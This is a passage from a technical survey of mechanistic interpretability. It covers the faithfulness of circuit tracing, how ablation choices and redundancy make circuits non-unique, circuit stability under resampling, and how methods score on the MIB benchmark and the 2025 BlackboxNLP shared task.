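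*Circuit Tracing* makes a broader comparison by changing features in both the original model and the local replacement model, then comparing the effects on later layers. After one layer, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement fell over more layers, and the size of the effects diverged much more than their direction. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs, with lower squared error after one layer, but for the largest dictionaries their error then grew slightly faster.

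If skipping made CLTs much less faithful in general, this test should have shown a clear gap. CLTs could still skip particular steps without much effect on the average, so it is still unknown how often this happens in language models. For now, a missing intermediate step in a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model lacks one, and a graph from per-layer transcoders is an easy additional check.

### Ablation values and extra links

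The approximations described so far affect which explanation a method returns. The way researchers test an explanation can also create differences, so even the same circuit can get two different scores.

Suppose that the parts inside a circuit contribute 2.5 to a logit difference of 4.0 and the parts outside contribute 1.5. Averaged over the dataset, the two contributions are 2.0 and 1.2. On the counterfactual prompt, which reverses the right answer, they are −2.5 and −1.5. If contributions simply add up, the three usual replacement values give these scores:

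| Replacement value | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Circuit's score divided by the model's | Faithfulness, corrected for the ablated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual | 1.0 | −4.0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The plain ratio ranges from 0.25 to 0.93 for the same circuit. The correction removes the differences here, but only because each type of ablation changes both contributions in the same proportion. If the parts outside the circuit averaged 0.3 instead of 1.2, mean ablation would give (2.8 − 2.3) / (4.0 − 2.3) = 0.29. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio under mean ablation, so it cannot be compared with a corrected score from another paper.

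According to *Circuit Tracing*, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. Makou and colleagues cite them for the point that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

The choice of which links to keep in the test can matter even more. Suppose component A adds 3.0 to the right answer's score directly and 1.0 through a later component B. A search finds the links from A to B and from B to the output, but misses A's direct link to the output. The strict (edge-level) test keeps only the two links in the circuit, so the circuit gets 1.0 out of 4.0. The lenient (source-level) test also keeps A's direct link, so the circuit gets a perfect score.

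Makou and colleagues found a gap of up to 85 percentage points between the two tests. Although that figure is a maximum, it is larger than most of the differences between methods that papers report. A score from the lenient test may partly reflect links that the search never selected.

The comparison of neurons with SAE features has the same weakness, because Arora and colleagues kept all the links between the units they chose. This treated both sides equally, so it did not necessarily change which came out ahead, but it makes both kinds of circuit look simpler than they are. The replacement and completeness scores of attribution graphs are computed from the graph itself, without ablation, so neither test applies to them and they are not comparable with a circuit's faithfulness.

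### Which disagreements would remain

More accurate gradients would do little to reconcile the two accounts of addition in GPT-J and Llama, because both teams used real patches for their main results. They disagree about how to describe what the MLP layers do with the numbers. Finer dictionaries are also unlikely to turn lookup tables into a helix, as long as training penalizes each active feature. Olah distinguishes a transcoder that captures the wrong mechanism from one that captures the right mechanism in a clumsy form, such as by approximating a geometric structure with many separate features. On that view, the lookup tables would make addition harder to understand without being false.

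In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic team describes its features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. The team suspects that some of the less important, roughly periodic features are artefacts. It also found important features that do not fit a set of waves, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, and takes these as a sign that the helix leaves something out. Better approximations in both methods might therefore bring the two descriptions closer without making them identical.

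On the greater-than task, a better cross-layer transcoder would not make up for choosing the features from a single prompt. Edge-level tests and exact patching could shrink the component circuit, but the neurons that perform the comparison would still look different from features that each respond to a few years.

The agreement on state capitals seems somewhat stronger given the CLT's bias toward skipping steps. A CLT that skips steps would tend to leave Texas out of the path from Dallas to Austin, so this bias is unlikely to explain why Texas appears in the CLT graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A direct link from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because skipping steps would produce such a link.

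## Whether there is a single correct circuit to find

If a model has several equally good circuits for a task, two searches can return different ones without either being wrong, and better approximations would not make them agree. Most circuit researchers assume that this doesn't happen. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis: each function of a network has a unique or nearly unique mechanism that is structurally distinct from any alternative. People who write about "the IOI circuit" take this for granted. Yet the same paper reports two subgraphs that both solve IOI with perfect accuracy, even though only 4.1% of the parts found in either subgraph are found in both. Accuracy is a lenient standard, because it doesn't measure how much higher a circuit scores the right name than the wrong one. Still, anyone who had found just one of these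 subgraphs could have taken it for the only mechanism.

### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose components A and B both detect the right answer. A later component produces a logit difference of 4 if it receives the signal from either or both, and 0 otherwise. Ablating A or B alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal. A search that scores each component separately therefore gives both a score of zero and drops them, leaving a circuit that can't do the task.

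A greedy search such as ACDC, which removes components one at a time and never restores them, avoids this failure, but its result depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests A first, it removes A and then keeps B, because removing B as well would lower the difference from 4 to 0. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness (ideally 0) | Can a component go without loss? |
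|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | No |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | No |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes, either one |

This model has a single correct circuit if the researcher wants to find every component that contributes to the answer. It has two if the goal is the smallest set of components that is enough to produce the answer. A search for the smallest faithful circuit must leave out some of the contributing components.

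Suppose instead that B is inactive while A works and takes over only when A is ablated, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. All the scores in the table stay the same, but a search that tries removing A first now returns B, which contributes nothing when the intact model does the task. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure what A and B write to the residual stream in a normal run.

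Real models can also use several routes at the same time. Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, who found that several pathways produced the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning. Each pathway drew on a different part of the context, such as the question or the reasoning so far.

The number of possible circuits grows quickly with redundancy. If a task depends on ten pairs of components, and either component in each pair is enough, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all fully faithful. Two of them chosen at random would typically share five of their ten components. Together they would contain 15 distinct components, so their overlap would be 5/15 = 0.33.

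### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. They tried both usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and writing down an algorithm and then locating it in the network.

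Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on one network, and the same algorithm could match different subspaces of that network. According to Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations rose sharply with the size of the network.

More than one circuit can compute the XOR of two inputs, a and b. A network could compute "a and not b" and "b and not a", and output true if either is true. It could also compute "a or b" and "a and b", and output true if the first is true and the second is false. A network with neurons for all four intermediate results could contain both circuits, and they would give the same output on every input.

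XOR has only four possible inputs, however, so an explanation has few cases to match. Researchers can test a language model on far more prompts and interventions, which should rule out many explanations, but the model's many components also allow many more. The toy networks show that the criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they give little idea of how many explanations would meet them in a language model.

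### How much a circuit depends on its data

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can repeat a circuit search and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A link's importance is its average effect over all prompts in the task, and any dataset only approximates that average.

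When every link in GPT-2 Small was patched on individual prompts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the standard deviation of a link's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When edge attribution patching (EAP) was used to estimate the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, so it does not make a circuit unstable by itself. If a link's effect has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.10. But a search also has to rank links. A second link with a true mean of 1.05 and the same spread would have a lower average than the first in about 36% of such samples, if the two vary independently. A model with thousands of links can have many this close to the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

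To see the effect on whole circuits, they used bootstrapping: they drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement and ran the full search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The averages below cover IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
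|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same kind of source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The last column is not a fair comparison, because there were no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement, a task on which circuits did badly. Bootstrapping also changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because a new dataset should bring at least as much sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts while individual links fluctuate, but that does not explain why the links fluctuated less with new prompts than with bootstrapping.

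The search settings also mattered. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit with 28 links and another returned one with 10. The two circuits shared only three links (an overlap of 0.086), yet their answers differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. One would expect this if the model had several circuits of similar quality.

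The results for IOI in the same model are less informative. All seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 links that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These circuits don't explain the behaviour, so their low overlap shows that the search was unreliable but gives little evidence about whether the model has several mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also count every link equally when they measure overlap, and they acknowledge that weighting links by importance might reveal a stable core.

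### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. In their copying task, a model is given five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and must produce the target next. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the model's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions, but a model might use different parts for rare and common words.

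Running ACDC on three separately sampled datasets for each condition, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy under the strict, edge-level test.

The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The same-band figure was slightly higher in all five models, by 0.013 to 0.032, so word frequency affects which links the search keeps. But repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands.

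These structural differences had little effect on performance. When the researchers tested a circuit on another sample from its own band, its accuracy averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the original sample. They also took the links that the search had kept in only one condition and added them to the links it had kept in all five. The added links raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, so links kept only for rare words, for example, also helped with common ones.

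In another experiment, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with that of a prompt from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. They made the swap at the layer where it worked best. This layer was late in every model, so the stream may already have contained the answer. The result therefore shows that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer the same way.

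Some differences between bands remained. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found on common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. The extra links also helped the condition they came from slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. That advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

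Makou and colleagues found no difference, so they checked whether their search and tests could detect one. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. The search and tests detected this difference in all six. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

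They also found 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, where the extra links again transferred well between conditions (94% to 99%). Circuits for rarer words were not larger here, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

The study covers one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the input, and it relies mainly on ACDC. A check with EAP-IG on the copying task also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band. ACDC keeps or removes each link for all token positions at once, so it would miss rare and common words using the same link at different positions. It would also miss different features inside one component. Makou and colleagues add that the two-rule task is artificial, and that their tests might not detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model even though they detected this clear division.

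### Whether the stable part is the mechanism

Someone who believes in a single mechanism can accept these results and argue that the recurring links are the mechanism, while the rest reflect chance in the search. The copying circuits offer some support for this view. Of the links that appeared in all five conditions, 57% to 82% also appeared in all three samples, compared with 1% or 2% of the links found in only one condition. The stable links include most of the known copying mechanism of previous token heads and induction heads.

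Ablating the circuits also supports this view. When Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's links from the full model, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. In the example with A and B, removing a circuit that contains only A would leave the behaviour intact. These models therefore do not seem to have two complete, separate routes for copying, and any alternative routes probably share some essential part.

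On their own, the links that appeared in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. When Makou and colleagues included every link that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, this larger set recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the models above 70 million parameters.

The 99% figure does not by itself establish a real core, because a majority vote can produce a working circuit even when the choices are arbitrary. In the model with ten pairs of interchangeable components, suppose five searches each keep one component from every pair at random. One member of each pair must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the majority core contains exactly one component from every pair and is fully faithful. All five searches agree on a given pair only one time in 16, so a circuit made only of the links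 common to all five would usually fail. The largest Pythia model shows the same pattern, even though no component in the example is privileged. The fact that the same links and heads reappear across samples is better evidence for a real core than the 99%.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of the variation. The search may be unstable, several smallest subgraphs may work equally well, or the model may contain independent pathways. They consider the first two well supported and the third possible but unproven, because testing it would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

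Even a stable list of components would not settle whether there is a single correct circuit. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover head kept its general role on IOI but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. Two circuits can therefore consist of the same heads and work differently.

Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on separate samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the links that most searches select. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to bootstrap their data and report how much the circuits overlap on average and how much their error varies. Nikankin and colleagues have already used bootstrapping to select links.

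These steps should remove many links that appear by chance, but voting can hide redundancy. If three components are interchangeable, each might appear in only a third of the searches, and a majority vote could drop all three. Reporting which links replace one another, as well as how often each appears, would help. Méloux and colleagues go further and suggest returning a probability distribution over whole graphs, which could preserve this information.

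### Features across training runs and prompts

Graphs of features also vary because the features themselves depend on the dictionary's training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features depended on the seed in several layers of three models and on two datasets. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE should be treated as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

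Two dictionaries can contain much the same information even if one splits features that the other keeps whole. When Li rewrote graphs from one seed in terms of another seed's features, pairing each feature with at most one counterpart recovered 22% of the whole graph, measured by squared size, while using combinations of features recovered 57%. Much of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from dividing the same information into features differently, although a large part of the graph remained unmatched.

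*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) compares graphs for different prompts while keeping the dictionary fixed. The graphs explain the score of a linear probe instead of the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity, from the residual stream. The study covers four concepts in Gemma-2 2B, with 100 prompts for each. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues interpret this as many circuits that share a core.

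The comparison may make the core look more stable than it is. A feature that is rarely active can't predict much, so choosing the best predictors favours common features. Random features are also a low baseline. If a random feature appears in 2% of the graphs, one six times as common appears in only 12%. And a common feature may not be specific to the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text.

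The same study shows that some graphs differ because they explain different outputs, not because of non-uniqueness, so both can be right. For toxicity, ablating the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token on every prompt but left the probe's score nearly unchanged at 101.8.

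### Maps that can find any algorithm

Researchers who test whether a model implements a given algorithm face a related problem. They need an alignment map, which specifies how the model's activations encode each variable of the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any neural network with any algorithm. With such a map, passing the test would reveal nothing about the network.

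Schoolbook addition shows how a network could pass a test for a carry variable it doesn't have. Setting the carry in 17 + 25 to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Suppose the network has no carry variable but gives a different activation for every sum. A flexible enough map between the activations and the variables of the schoolbook method could memorise which activations belong to sums with a carry. When the researcher sets the carry to 0, the map could return a vector very close to the activation for 15 + 17, and the network would answer 32 even though the map had supplied the carry.

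This makes it hard to test Mueller and colleagues' suggestion that Llama-3.1 8B might represent the carry nonlinearly. A more flexible map could probably find such a representation, but it might also find one in a model that never carries.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Layers read the residual stream linearly, so a later layer could also read a variable that a linear map can find. This makes a positive result more meaningful, but a linear map can miss information that the model uses in a nonlinear form. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer.

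Another reply is to allow nonlinear maps but control for their flexibility. A researcher could fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, then repeat the procedure with a randomly initialised network, much as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs. If the map also succeeds on the random network, its success provides little evidence about the trained one. Such controls can expose a map that is too powerful, but they don't establish how much complexity to accept in return for higher accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit once maps can be nonlinear. They keep causal abstraction but conclude that it needs an explicit assumption about how models encode information.

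### Testing whether two models share an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to name the algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so they generate variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.

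They then compare hidden states by measuring how well a linear map turns one model's states into another's. If the two models use different algorithms, a model should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they use the same algorithm, a model's own variants should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the variants are closer in half of the comparisons and 0 when they are always closer. For example, congruity is 0.7 if the variants are closer in 13 of 20 comparisons.

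Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and created 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

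On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. However, the families also differ in training data, which could make their hidden states less alike even if they used the same algorithm. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

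The test does not fully avoid the problem of multiple circuits, because a researcher needs a circuit to know which components to change. In the example with A and B, a researcher using the circuit with only A would treat B as safe to alter, while one using the circuit with only B would treat A as safe to alter. Congruity also cannot show which of two accounts of one model is correct. But it could help show whether GPT-J and Llama3-8B add numbers in the same way, and so how far the helix and the collection of rules are competing explanations.

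## Benchmarks that put methods on one scale

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from separate papers, and few are comparable. A fair comparison needs the same model, prompts, counterfactuals and test for every method, because changing any of these can change the result, as happened with the IOI and copying circuits. It also needs the same measure of size, because any method can reach perfect faithfulness by keeping the whole model.

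A task can have several good circuits, so a benchmark for ordinary models should grade a circuit by what it does when the rest of the model is ablated. Overlap with a reference circuit is a useful measure for models that researchers have built to contain a known circuit.

### The tasks and tracks of MIB

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes all five conditions. Its four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, which consists of school science questions split into easy and hard sets. The prompt for each colour question includes the answer, so the task tests whether the model can pick the right letter rather than recall a fact. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model answers at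 least 75% of the prompts correctly, which limits GPT-2 Small to IOI.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. Researchers find circuits on a training set and can tune their methods on a validation set and a public test set. To get a score on the private test set, they have to upload their results. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on MIB, lists 10,000 training prompts for IOI but only 110 for the colour questions, which have 50 prompts in each test set. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a small difference on that task means little.

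MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit either a subgraph or a score for every component or link, and MIB uses the scores to build subgraphs. In the causal variable track, they submit a reversible map from an activation to a set of features and name the features that are supposed to hold one variable of a given algorithm. MIB then swaps those features between prompts and measures interchange intervention accuracy.

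### Scoring circuits of every size

The circuit track uses faithfulness as defined earlier, with counterfactual ablation. MIB evaluates nine circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and adds the full model as a tenth point. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Here are two invented rankings of a model's links, with fewer points than MIB uses:

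| Share of links kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Ranking B | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 0.53 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives A a CPR of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.93. B does worse with small circuits, but at 50% its preference for the right answer is twice as strong as the full model's. This overshoot improves B's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

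To compare circuits made of links, whole components and parts of components, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ_(u,v)∈C |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the circuit's links from a component u to a component v. N_u is the set of entries in u's vector, and N_C is the set of entries that belong to the circuit. Suppose a circuit has two links from attention heads, whose entries it keeps in full, and one link from an MLP layer, where it keeps 192 of 768 entries. Its count is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, which MIB divides by the number of possible links. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing links, so an early head uses more of the allowed circuit size than a late one.

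MIB calls these entries neurons, in the wide sense mentioned at the start. An MLP activation writes to nearly all of these entries, so a circuit that used just one activation would seem to need almost the whole layer. SAE and transcoder features also write to nearly all of them, so it is not obvious how the count could include those features either.

### What the baselines scored

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs, the form of integrated gradients that changes the model's input step by step, was the best method on average. The private test scores that Arad and colleagues list support this finding. The averages below cover eleven combinations of task and model, with addition and subtraction counted as one task. The last column is for a model with a known circuit, which is discussed later.

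| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR | Link recovery (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.72 | not listed | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

The CMD and CPR columns cannot come from the same circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85. A curve with that CPR must have an area of at least 0.85 above 1, so its CMD would be at least 0.85, but the reported CMD is 0.03. The same link scores must have been ranked in two ways. Sorting by signed score puts links that help the right answer first, while sorting by absolute size also brings in links that work against it.

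Exact measurements sometimes did worse than estimates. Patching every link separately gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02. Measuring links one at a time misses their interactions, which can badly distort a ranking, as Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show in *Slaying the Hydra*. In GPT-2 Small, ordinary patching rated the backup name movers above the name movers (0.74 against 0.14), because the backups take over when the name movers are ablated. When the team held downstream components at their original values, the order reversed (0.60 for the backups against 1.16 for the name movers).

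It is unclear whether something similar happened in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching did well in GPT-2 Small, where backups certainly exist, so a distorted ranking need not ruin the score. EAP-IG-inputs may have an advantage because it changes the whole input at once, so it measures each link while the others are also partly changed. A method's result on one task in one model is a poor guide to how it will do on another model.

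### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for a shared task in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them in the circuit track.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. They averaged the link scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a learned mask, and then averaged all four. This last combination had the highest CPR on the three combinations of task and model that they entered:

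| | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Nikankin and colleagues improved the step that turns scores into a circuit. Some links had a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so they resampled the training data and removed the links whose sign was unstable. They also kept a fixed proportion of links with positive scores, and chose the links by integer programming instead of greedily. Their CPR beat that of EAP-IG-inputs in seven of the nine combinations they entered. Their CMD was mostly about the same, at 0.01 to 0.08, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45 against 0.14.

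Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching showed much the same pattern. The two methods are very different, but both appeared to do very well on GPT-2 Small, the model that circuit research has studied most, and failed on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method depends on which score is used. Many results are also missing, sometimes for lack of memory or processors, so averaging whatever each team submitted would favor teams that entered only the easier combinations. The competition did not measure computing time.

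### A leaderboard score of 5.6

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, MAttr, is now in first place, with an average score of 5.6 on the private test set against 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr trains one mask while randomly varying the number of parts it may keep, which produces a ranking of the parts for all circuit sizes.

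If the leaderboard average is a CPR, as the benchmark's main score is, a circuit that always matched the full model exactly would score 1. MAttr's average of 5.6 would then mean that its circuits usually prefer the right answer several times as strongly as the model they are supposed to explain. The part of the area below 1 can contribute at most 1 point, so most of MAttr's lead of 3.65 must come from this overshoot, unless the second-placed circuits are worse than ablating everything.

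The training objective encourages this because it maximises the logit difference. The resulting circuits may help someone who wants to change the model, but they describe the intact model's behaviour less accurately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also attribute most of MAttr's lead in CPR to overshoot. In their comparison on the public test set, one run of their method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD than the circuits released with MAttr.

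Arora and colleagues acknowledge the overshoot problem and point out a second one, that CPR and CMD measure circuit size on a linear scale although most of MIB's test points are at small sizes. The range from 50% to 100% of the model makes up half the area, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there. The range from 0.1% to 2% makes up less than 2%. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the links and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, as good as the best entries. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 320 links, far more than the 68 in ACDC's greater-than circuit. Many of the very low CMD values in MIB are therefore weak evidence of whether small circuits work.

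Their replacement, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Sizes from 0.1% to 2% therefore get 43% of the weight, and overshoot does not raise the score. The paper calls this share interchange intervention accuracy, although it involves no hypothesised algorithm. The measure loses sensitivity to partial effects, since a circuit whose logit difference falls from 4.0 to 0.1 still counts as fully successful.

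Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two scores that measure the effects of ablating the circuit itself. Kill is the share of the task's performance that the ablation removes, or 1 minus the circuit completeness ratio. Net is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. For example, if completeness is 0.20, kill is 0.80. If the ablation also removes 30% of performance on one other task and 10% on another, the average damage is 0.20 and net is 0.60. A low net score can mean that a circuit consists largely of general-purpose parts, which faithfulness alone would not show.

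JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on both scores, but the same people designed JuntaLearner and the scores. Net also depends on which other tasks the researcher chooses. Two tasks that share a mechanism, such as two kinds of copying, would lower each other's Net score even if both circuits were right.

### Models with a known circuit

In ordinary models, a faithful circuit may differ from the one the model uses. Researchers avoid this problem with models built around a known program, such as those in InterpBench. They write the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the Tracr compiler turns it into weights. InterpBench then uses the compiled model as a template to train a second transformer, whose weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

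MIB includes one InterpBench model and measures how well each method recovers the links in its true circuit. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen link from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen link from outside it, so chance is 0.5. If the true circuit's two links score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three other links score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true link ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.83.

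The results in the table above nearly reverse the order of the gradient methods. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average scores on ordinary models but the lowest link recovery of the four, at 0.71. EAP with mean ablation does much worse than the others on ordinary models but recovers links better than two of them. The test used a single model, so the differences could be partly due to chance, and the random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests a fair amount of noise. Even so, a method that does well on one kind of test cannot be assumed to do well on the other.

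Tan and colleagues used more cases, but such models are hard to make. They tried to train InterpBench-style models for 30 more combinations of program and model, and only 8 passed their check that the trained model reproduced the intended computation. On 16 cases held back from training, their graph neural network had a median AUROC of 0.946, and a method adapted from research on explaining graph networks had 0.950. Without the connections that let the graph neural network compare neighbouring links, its median fell only to 0.926, so most of its success did not depend on them. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to models of this kind.

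That restriction seems right, because similar weight distributions do not guarantee similar computation. An InterpBench model runs one short program, and its designers chose in advance which parts would carry it out. A language model learns thousands of tasks, reuses heads between them and has backups that nobody planned. A method that fails on InterpBench has a problem worth fixing, since the task should be easier there. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, particularly for a method like Tan and colleagues' network, which learned from other models of the same kind as those in InterpBench.

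### Testing variables and features

MIB's second track includes RAVEL, an older benchmark that tests whether a method can separate the attributes of one entity. MIB uses the country, continent and language of cities. If a researcher replaces the features that supposedly hold Paris's country with their values for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe". Swapping the whole vector would change the continent as well.

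The table gives the percent accuracy of several methods in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers and sets of counterfactuals. The last two columns cover the colour questions, where the variables are the position of the correct option and the answer letter.

| How the features are found | Continent | Country | Language | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
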